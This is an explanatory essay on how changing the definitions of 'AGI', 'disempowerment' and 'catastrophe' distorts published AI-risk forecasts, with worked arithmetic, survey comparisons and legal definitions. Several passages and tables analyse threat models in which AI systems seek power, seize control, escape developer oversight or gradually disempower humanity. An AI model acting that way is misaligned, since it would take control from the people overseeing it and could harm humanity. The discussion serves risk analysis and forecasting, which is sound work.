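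Suppose she would now give 4% under the old definition. The reported rise of 7 points is then (12 − 4) + (4 − 5), or 8 − 1. The new definition added 8 points, and her probability for the kind of catastrophe she originally asked about fell by 1. It would be badly misleading to report that her estimate of the risk had more than doubled.

The second bracket still combines the effect of evidence with the effect of new scenarios. To separate them, she can ask what probability she would have given under the old definition if someone had described the new scenario to her before the evidence came in. If the answer is 7%, the scenario raised her estimate by 2 points and the evidence lowered it by 3.

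There is another way to divide up the 7 points. Suppose she would have given the new definition 10% when she made her first report.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| First report | **5%** | 10% |
| Second report | 4% | **12%** |

She published only the figures in bold. If we compare the definitions using her old beliefs, the change of meaning accounts for 5 points and the change of belief for 2. The two calculations differ because her credence in the futures that only the new definition includes rose from 5% to 8%. Both calculations are correct, but she can seldom supply the 10%, since she may not have thought of those futures when she made her first report. The 4% is easier to get if she remembers her old definition.

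### Which new proposition continues the old one

Remembering the definition isn't always enough, because a new idea can split one proposition into two. Roussos therefore separates awareness growth into two stages. In "awareness revision", a person works out how her new propositions relate to her old ones, including which are the same. In "belief extension", she assigns credences to them. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule for the second, such as Reverse Bayesianism. His evidence is cases like Mahtani's singer in the shower, where keeping the old ratios gave the wrong answer.

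Suppose our forecaster used to treat "catastrophe" and "takeover" as the same thing. After she reads about the slow loss, her old question about catastrophe could be read as asking about "takeover" or about the broader "takeover or slow loss". Her credence is now 4% in the first and 12% in the second. She can't use evidence about AI to determine which of them she was originally asking about.

Roussos's model leaves this choice open, but he proposes that people should make it conservatively, keeping whatever earlier reasoning about their propositions the new idea hasn't affected. "Takeover" looks like the natural continuation if she had always reasoned about how an AI system might seize control, but the broader proposition fits better if she had asked how often powerful technologies ruin the societies that adopt them.

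To save the rule, a defender of Reverse Bayesianism might go further and say that every important new idea changes the meaning of the old claims. Steele and Stefánsson call this "rather ad hoc" and say it would be better to modify the rule.

The same move would make the test useless for AI forecasts. If every new idea changed the meaning of "catastrophe", nobody could hold the old definition fixed, and we could never say that a forecaster who had learned something new had changed her mind about the original question.

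In Steele and Stefánsson's own model, a proposition is a function from awareness contexts to sets of possibilities, which suggests a better way to distinguish applying a term to a new case from redefining it. The forecaster applies the same function to a new context when she realises that several AI systems could take over together, but she replaces the function when she decides to count a slow loss that her old definition excluded. Because basic propositions are left uninterpreted in the model, we can't use it to tell which of these has happened. We also need to know what she meant by the term, which is much easier if she wrote down her definition.

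### Sharper concepts and changed subjects

People often have good reasons to change a definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, which he called explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning it helps people state general laws or theorems. One of his examples was replacing "warmer", which we judge by feel, with "temperature", which we measure with a thermometer.

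Astronomers did something similar with "planet" in 2006. Until then they had recognised nine planets without an agreed definition, but they had begun to find other bodies much like Pluto, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto. The International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto did not meet the last condition, so the number of recognised planets fell to eight.

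The formula applies here too. If astronomers had kept the old usage and added only Eris, they would have counted ten planets. The change from nine to eight is then (8 − 10) + (10 − 9), where the new definition removed two planets and the discovery added one. Because astronomers announced the new definition, people could tell why the count had fallen.

Peter Strawson objected that explication can "change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates the problem with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, which raises the puzzle of whether the plate is really warm, cold or neither. A thermometer gives a definite temperature but doesn't explain what was puzzling about warmth.

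Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. He said nobody would accuse a bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife because he uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices. Patrick Maher, another philosopher, pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem was not how to use a pocketknife.

Maher's point implies that the dispute depends on what the person asking wanted to know. Suppose a forecaster replaces "AI ruins humanity's future" with "fewer than one billion people are alive in 2100". The replacement works very well for someone who wants to compare forecasts from different years. But someone worried about humanity's future gets an answer to a different question, because a world in which ten billion people live as captives would not count as ruin under the new definition.

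Pinder argues that Strawson's position was subtler than the famous phrase suggests. Strawson accepted that a constructed concept could help with a philosophical problem if it stayed close to the ordinary one and its departures were "plainly shown". Pinder also distinguishes full explication, where the new concept replaces the old one for some theoretical purpose, from partial explication, where people go on using both. The complaint about changing the subject applies to full explication with concepts designed for science. To use the formula, a forecaster needs partial explication, because she can't calculate the 4% without her old definition.

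### Cases that no definition foresaw

Even a very careful definition at the start might not let her avoid all this. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts can't be defined completely, because they have what he called "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies.

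Waismann imagines going next door and seeing a cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Nothing people have said or done with the word "cat" so far settles whether it is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

Shapiro and Roberts also discuss Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". People could usually assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, adoption and stepmothers aside, raised it. Once technology allowed different women to do these things, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother.

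The definition of "catastrophe" can fail in much the same way. In the future described earlier, people hand the running of the world to AI systems and live well, so they lose control of the future without having a bad one. People often talk as though the two happen together, and a forecaster who had never considered them separately may find that she can't tell from her definition whether this future is a catastrophe.

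Some philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, because they think science can discover what gold is. Waismann would have disagreed. He used gold as an example of open texture, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Even if he was wrong about gold, science will not discover whether a comfortable life under AI rule is a catastrophe. Shapiro and Roberts note that how we classify things depends on our purposes. For example, we group tomatoes with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in biology.

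Open texture can make the result of the formula uncertain. Suppose the forecaster gives 3% to comfortable futures under AI rule. Her new definition counts them as catastrophes, but her old one doesn't settle whether they are. If we leave them out, her present credence under the old definition is 4%, so the change of meaning accounts for 8 points and her belief has fallen by 1. If we include them, her credence is 7%, so the change of meaning accounts for 5 points and her belief has risen by 2. We can't say whether she now thinks catastrophe in the original sense is more likely until someone decides whether the old definition covers these futures.

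Shapiro and Roberts note that when a case like this turns up, people can decide it one way or the other, let the word have more than one sense, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A forecaster can also prepare for such cases with a default clause, such as one that counts any future her definition doesn't clearly cover as "not a catastrophe". This protects the partition from most surprises, but something strange and dreadful may then end up on the "not" side, which would tempt people to redefine the term again.

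Open texture is different from ignorance of the facts. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. If people can't tell whether an AI system secretly controls a government, a forecaster can have a credence that it does, and evidence could settle the matter. But more evidence won't help if everyone knows exactly how the world is run and still can't agree whether to call it a catastrophe.

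### Borderline outcomes

"Catastrophe" is also vague, as "tall" and "heap" are. Human extinction is clearly a catastrophe and one accidental death clearly isn't, but no exact number of deaths separates the two. Waismann thought more precise rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for instance, that we could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. A forecaster could likewise set a minimum number of deaths for a catastrophe.

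If she doesn't, a borderline disaster raises a question about the law of excluded middle, which says that "C or not-C" is always true. Theories of vagueness give different answers:

- Epistemicists hold that "catastrophe" has an exact boundary that we can't find. Either C or not-C is true of the disaster, although nobody knows which.
- Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making the word precise, and call a statement true if it is true on all of them. Each precise version puts the disaster on one side or the other, so "C or not-C" is true. But the versions disagree about the side, so neither C nor not-C is true by itself.
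- In a common three-valued logic, C has a middle value, between true and false, and so does not-C. An "or" statement takes the higher of its two parts' values, so "C or not-C" also has the middle value and isn't true.

Suppose our forecaster gives 4% to clear catastrophes, 3% to borderline ones and 93% to futures that clearly aren't catastrophes. For a supervaluationist, her credence in C is from 4% to 7%, depending on how we make "catastrophe" precise, and P(C) and P(not-C) add up to one on each precise version. On the three-valued view, she gives 4% to C being true, 93% to not-C being true and 3% to neither being true.

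A defender of the partition can handle borderline cases by asking whether the outcome is *clearly* a catastrophe, which gives 4% for "yes" and 96% for "no". "Clearly" is a little vague too, so a numerical threshold works better, if people can accept that one death more or less might decide the answer. Whether an outcome is borderline has little to do with whether anyone has conceived of it, since even a disaster that people have described in complete detail can be borderline.

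### Whether lasting misery should count

Vredenburgh's exchange with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne shows how people can argue openly about a definition. Vredenburgh objected that reductions in wellbeing were "notably absent" from the original paper's definition of destruction, which covered extinction, population collapse and the loss of meaningful choice. She thinks AI systems might compete with people for resources until the average human life was so bad that the situation was on a par with extinction, and that such a future deserves to be called an existential threat.

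Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition left this out. They describe choosing a definition as "conceptual engineering", which aims to find a version of the term that is useful for some purpose, since no version is uniquely correct. This is a reasonable defence of redefinition. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety presumably wants to avoid centuries of misery as well as extinction, so a definition that includes both may serve it better.

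They then ask whether including lasting misery would change their estimate much, that is, how large the first bracket in the formula is. In their simple model, either people and AI systems coexist peacefully, people control AI, or AI controls people. They find it hard to see how lasting misery could arise in the first two cases, although controlling AI might reduce people to subsistence. In the third, they think AI would have to intend the misery. They suggest that competition for resources would not stop once people were barely surviving, but would push them on to extinction.

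That last step is doubtful. People might keep a small share of resources without anyone intending it, because taking the rest wasn't worth the trouble or because rival AI systems held one another back. But a better reason to expect a small change is that the old definition already covers many of the miserable futures. Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 10% under the old definition, and she gives lasting misery a 3% probability. If people have also lost the ability to make meaningful choices in two thirds of those miserable futures, the new definition adds only 1 point.

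Vredenburgh's commentary also adds a scenario, Kasirzadeh's slow weakening of institutions, which we should keep separate from the new meaning. She compares it to a financial crisis in which banks reduced their cash reserves over decades and the system seemed sturdy until it reached a tipping point. AI could do this kind of damage without becoming extremely powerful, so a technical plateau might not save humanity. If the result were extinction, it would also count under the old definition. Cappelen and colleagues make the related point that the two distinctions are independent. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors in lasting misery, and AI systems could gather power slowly before killing everyone.

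However, part of their reply comes close to doing what critics of the two-way partition complain about. They say that if relatively weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau on their definition, because the systems had been powerful enough to cause extinction. That keeps their scheme intact, but a forecaster may have to change her numbers. Suppose the moderate optimist gave the technical plateau a 0.5 chance by thinking only about scientific barriers, and a tenth of the futures with such barriers end in slow destruction anyway. That adds 0.05 to her original 0.0625, so her probability of destruction should be about 0.11. If she adopts their definition of "plateau" but keeps the old number, her estimate will be far too low.

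### Announcing a new definition

Forecasters can legitimately redefine a term if they announce the change and restate their old estimates under the new definition. The forecaster in the table could publish two series, one going from 5% to 4% under the old definition and the other from 10% to 12% under the new one. Readers could then see that she had become less worried about a takeover and more worried about catastrophe in the wider sense. Reporting only a rise from 5% to 12% would show neither change, because the two figures use different definitions.

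If she can't honestly restate the old figure because she had never thought about the added futures, she can report 4% and 12% today and start a new series. Survey organisers usually can't ask last year's respondents how they would have answered a different question, but they can randomly give half of this year's respondents the old wording and half the new. The difference between the groups' average answers is an estimate of how much the new wording matters.

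A forecaster should also score her old forecasts by their original definitions. If she gave 5% to a takeover and humanity slowly loses its influence instead, she can't claim to have given that outcome 5%. She can name people in advance to decide cases that the definition doesn't settle, but this also changes the question a little, because she is now forecasting what those people will say.

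## How "AGI", "disempowerment" and "catastrophe" have been redefined

People have changed what they mean by "AGI", "disempowerment" and "catastrophe", and we can trace the changes through dated charters, contracts, surveys and laws. But they announced many of these changes, and some of the largest gaps between published figures have little to do with what the words mean.

### Artificial general intelligence before and after 2018

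"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that is about as capable as a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that requires an AGI to rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

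A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. An AI system that beats people at 60% of paid work and is useless for the rest would meet the charter's definition but not the one from 1997, which requires it to be usable almost everywhere. A system that did every job exactly as well as the people now doing it might meet the 1997 definition but would not meet the charter's, because it wouldn't outperform anyone.

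In 2023 Google DeepMind divided AGI into levels. Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading language models counted as "Emerging AGI" on this scale. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by the term.

### A definition worth $100 billion

For several years, a lot of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the company's technology.

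The charter's definition is too loose to settle when that has happened. In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. In the summary Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In The Decoder's summary of the same report, the systems would have to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and earn those returns.

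An AI product that could earn $100 billion from advertising but couldn't do most jobs would be AGI under the first summary but not the second. A system that could do most jobs but made almost no profit because of competition would be AGI under the charter but not under either version of the contract.

The companies hadn't disclosed the 2023 agreement, so until The Information reported it, anyone who heard that Microsoft's rights lasted until AGI would naturally have assumed the charter's definition. This redefinition comes closer to a hidden conceptual change than any of the other changes to the term.

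Later changes were public. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. This changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached, but in February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition remained the same. On 27 April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, take this to mean that the AGI clause is gone.

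### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the term measurable. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

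Hendrycks and colleagues applied one definition of AGI to both GPT-4 (2023), which scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025), which scored 57%, so the 30-point rise reflects a change in AI. GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

"A Definition of AGI" says its definition differs from OpenAI's because it concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A system could score 100% under this definition and still lack the specialised know-how that most well-paid work requires. Another could outperform people at most paid work but score zero for storing memories.

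The score also depends on how one averages the ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and recomputes the scores with averages that penalise weak areas more heavily. If xᵢ is the fraction of the available marks that a system earns for ability i, the general formula is

score = (average of xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

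With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, weak areas count for more, and as p approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any single ability is zero. Applying it to the marks that Hendrycks and colleagues published gives these results:

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

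GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on which row's rule is used. But the choice of rule doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because under every rule a score of 100% requires full marks for all ten abilities. The two-way partition into "AGI" and "not AGI" is therefore more stable here than the measure of distance from AGI.

### Two dates from one forecasting platform

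Metaculus, a platform where people publish and update forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an old contest for conversational programs. The system must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The question about a "general" system sets harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and the physical assembly of a model car.

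| Median forecast | In October 2025 | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| First "general" AI | June 2033 | February 2033 |

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasts put the arrival of AGI in 2028 under one set of criteria and in 2033 under another. The gap of nearly five years comes from the criteria, since both forecasts are from the same platform at the same time, though not from exactly the same forecasters.

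The forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by eight months during eight months of rapid progress, though the question's criteria stayed the same. Forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would bother to run this odd collection of tests on a single system. If so, the date partly reflects what they expected testers to do, and someone who reads it as a forecast only about AI slightly misreads it.

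### Whether AGI arrived in September 2026

Metaculus also asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. This question doesn't require a definition of AGI, only a record of what labs say, and in October 2025 forecasters put the probability at 1%. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Even a question about claims would be hard to resolve in this case, because it isn't clear whether a president's personal belief counts as a claim by the lab.

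When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that no contract depended on the term any more. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel and affected Microsoft's rights, but by September it would have done neither.

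Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

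We can tell whether the critics disagree with Brockman about facts or about the word by holding a definition fixed and seeing whether the disagreement remains. It remains with Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, because he made a prediction about Astra that anyone can check. He told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

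The charter's definition also leaves the factual question of whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for Astra, which range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Such scores aren't enough to answer that question, but evidence from workplaces could be.

Other disputes disappear once the definition is fixed. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. He argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because there was no fixed limit on what people could ask them to do. He thinks a system can be general without being very good. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read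 the whole internet. Both men know how much text these models learn from, but they disagree about whether general intelligence includes learning efficiently.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that anyone can currently settle whether Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. She also objects to the charter's definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. On her view, a change in the labour market could make a system an AGI, or stop it from being one, without any change to the system.

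Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He used "AGI" to mean human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. He and Brockman could agree on everything Astra can do, even though his forecast and Brockman's announcement sound incompatible.

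People also have to agree on which system they are judging. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra helped put it in a form a computer could check. AGI Society observes that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. This matters more for Metaculus's weak-AGI question, which requires a single system, than for the charter, which uses the plural "systems".

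Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance and failed under three others, including one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He couldn't decide under economic definitions without evidence of machines replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so another judge might reach different verdicts.

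Some of those verdicts may also change as AI improves. His case on learning efficiency rested partly on the best competition entry in 2025 scoring 24% on puzzles that people solve easily. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on a newer, more interactive test in the same series, and 99.9% with a setup that kept its earlier reasoning available between steps. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, still did not call Astra an AGI, because its definition requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test covers only some of those skills.

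### Who loses power, and how

In a 2021 report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used "disempowerment" for the result of a takeover. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He multiplied six probabilities:

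0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first five probabilities cover the steps from it being possible to build such systems to their gaining power over everyone. The last, 0.95, is the probability that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, so Carlsmith allowed a 5% chance that it wouldn't be. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He kept the same definition, so the increase reflects a change of mind about the original question.

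In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, which matches Carlsmith's first estimate only by coincidence, because the survey question has no deadline and doesn't require AI systems to seek power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that only one of these two definitions covers. The loss would be permanent and severe, so it fits the wording that AI Impacts had already used in 2022. Carlsmith's definition excludes it because the loss needs no AI system that seeks power. A survey respondent who learns of this scenario from the paper can therefore count it without changing the question, but a forecaster using Carlsmith's definition cannot.

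In January 2026 researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead the user to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They called this "disempowerment" too, but made clear that they meant individual users. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

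The table sorts some invented outcomes by these four uses of the word.

| Outcome | Carlsmith, 2021 | AI Impacts surveys | *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | Anthropic study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control overnight and keep it | Yes | Yes | No, too sudden | No |
| People lose all influence over two centuries, and no AI system seeks power | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A few people use obedient AI to rule everyone else for ever | No | Unclear | Unclear | No |
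| A man lets a chatbot write every message to his wife and regrets it | No | No | No | Yes |

The third row is unclear because "the human species" could mean people in general or any people at all. If a hundred humans still rule the world, one respondent might say the species has kept its power, while another might say that nearly all of the species has lost power.

The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, or 0.08%. That figure is a frequency among conversations, whereas the 5% figure from 2023 is the probability of a single event that would affect the whole species. If a newspaper reported that researchers had put "AI disempowerment" at 5% in 2023 and 0.08% in 2026, readers might wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen by a factor of about sixty.

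### From fifty casualties to extinction

Definitions of "catastrophe" are easier to compare because many include a number. The lowest threshold is in SB 53, a law on advanced AI that California adopted in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve an AI model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

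The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, set a much higher threshold in its 2022 tournament. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (now over 800 million people) within five years. It asked about extinction separately, and defined that to include any fall in the population to below 5,000.

For their survival stories, Cappelen and his co-authors used a definition of destruction that includes the loss of meaningful choice, even if nobody dies. It counts a fall in population short of extinction only if the fall is drastic and lasts thousands of years.

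| Invented outcome | SB 53 | Tournament: catastrophe | Tournament: extinction | Cappelen and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system attacks a power grid on its own, causing $3 billion in damage and no deaths | Yes | No | No | No |
| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus that kills 400 million people in two years | Yes | No | No | No |
| A similar virus kills 2.5 billion, and the population recovers within 200 years | Yes | Yes | No | No |
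| People slowly lose the power to make meaningful choices, and nobody dies | No | No | No | Yes |
| An AI system kills everyone in a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every definition classifies every outcome in the table, so all four partitions are complete, but their classifications differ on four of the five rows. The definitions also can't be ordered from mild to severe, because the slow loss of choice (row four) meets one of the most demanding definitions but not the least demanding.

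The definitions differ reasonably because they serve different purposes. California's legislators wanted companies to plan for accidents that might happen in the next few years, and a law that applied only after 800 million deaths would be useless for that. Their definition is a problem only if someone compares a probability of "catastrophic" harm under SB 53 with one from the tournament.

The tournament's results reveal how far an estimate can move with the threshold, because the same people answered both questions. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 were experts on various risks. These are median probabilities for AI as the cause by 2100:

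| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is 5.6 times their figure for extinction, and the experts' figure for catastrophe is 4 times theirs for extinction. The experts' figure for catastrophe is also 5.6 times the superforecasters'. So if one article quotes the superforecasters on catastrophe and another quotes them on extinction, they will seem to disagree with themselves as much as they disagree with the experts on catastrophe.

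A Metaculus question isolates the same effect. It asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The question's series defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10%. In June 2026, the 329 forecasters who had answered put the probability at 30%, so by their estimate, raising the threshold from 10% to 95% would reduce any estimated probability of AI catastrophe to 30% of its original value.

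### When a narrower question gets a higher answer

The 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers gives good reason to doubt that the meanings of the words explain every such gap. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which the survey called the full automation of labour, and the median date was 2116, as Aguilera Briones also notes.

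A difference in meaning doesn't easily explain the 69-year gap. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Anyone with consistent beliefs should therefore give a date for occupations that is no later than their date for tasks.

A likelier explanation is that the two wordings made people think of different things. Someone who reads "every task" may picture a very capable machine, while someone who reads "every occupation" after estimating dates for particular jobs may picture nurses, judges and priests, and give a later date. If so, neither group redefined anything, and their answers would have been more consistent if each had considered the other question first.

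The same survey asked about extinction or similar disempowerment in three ways.

| What causes it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question is narrower than the first, yet its median answer was twice as high. Any extinction caused by people failing to control an AI system is also caused by AI advances, but a dictator with obedient AI weapons could bring about the first outcome without the second.

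The doubling arises partly because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The means differ by only about a fifth. The rest of the gap could come from chance or from the wording, since "inability to control" describes a route to disaster that a respondent might not otherwise have considered. If the wording is the cause, the question produced a small growth in awareness.

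So a survey that only varies the wording can't distinguish a change of meaning from a change in what people think about. Adding a short sorting task would help. After giving her probability, each respondent could sort a few described outcomes, such as those in the tables above, into those that count and those that don't. If two groups sort the outcomes differently, they were answering different questions. If they sort them the same way but give different probabilities, the wording has probably affected what they thought about.

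### Questions that nobody could reinterpret

Forecasters have sometimes kept a definition fixed until events settled the question. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that was the first test in the series ARC Prize now runs. The question opened in July 2024 and resolved on 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that had scored 87.5%.

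The median forecast had been July 2026, and the middle half ran from June 2025 to March 2028, so the event came before that range began. Only four people had taken part, which is too few to say much about forecasters in general. But nobody could defend the forecast by changing what 85% meant afterwards. The forecasters had been wrong about how fast AI would improve, and they could learn from it.

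ARC Prize then released harder tests, because it holds that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. Each test has its own name, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so readers can tell a score on the newest one from a score on the first. "AGI" has had no such labels to distinguish its meanings, which is why Agüera y Arcas can date its arrival to the first language models and Hassabis can put it a few years in the future.

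The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to define "AGI" with a bet. At the end of 2024 they chose ten tasks and agreed that if AI completed at least eight by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

One of the ten tasks is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, with little or no human help. A few days later OpenAI announced that Astra had done this for the Navier–Stokes proof. Brundage could count that as progress on the task, and Marcus could answer that one proof from OpenAI's own model isn't an arbitrary proof from the literature. Because they wrote the task down in advance, their disagreement would be about the word "arbitrary", and a trial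 on a random sample of published proofs could settle it.
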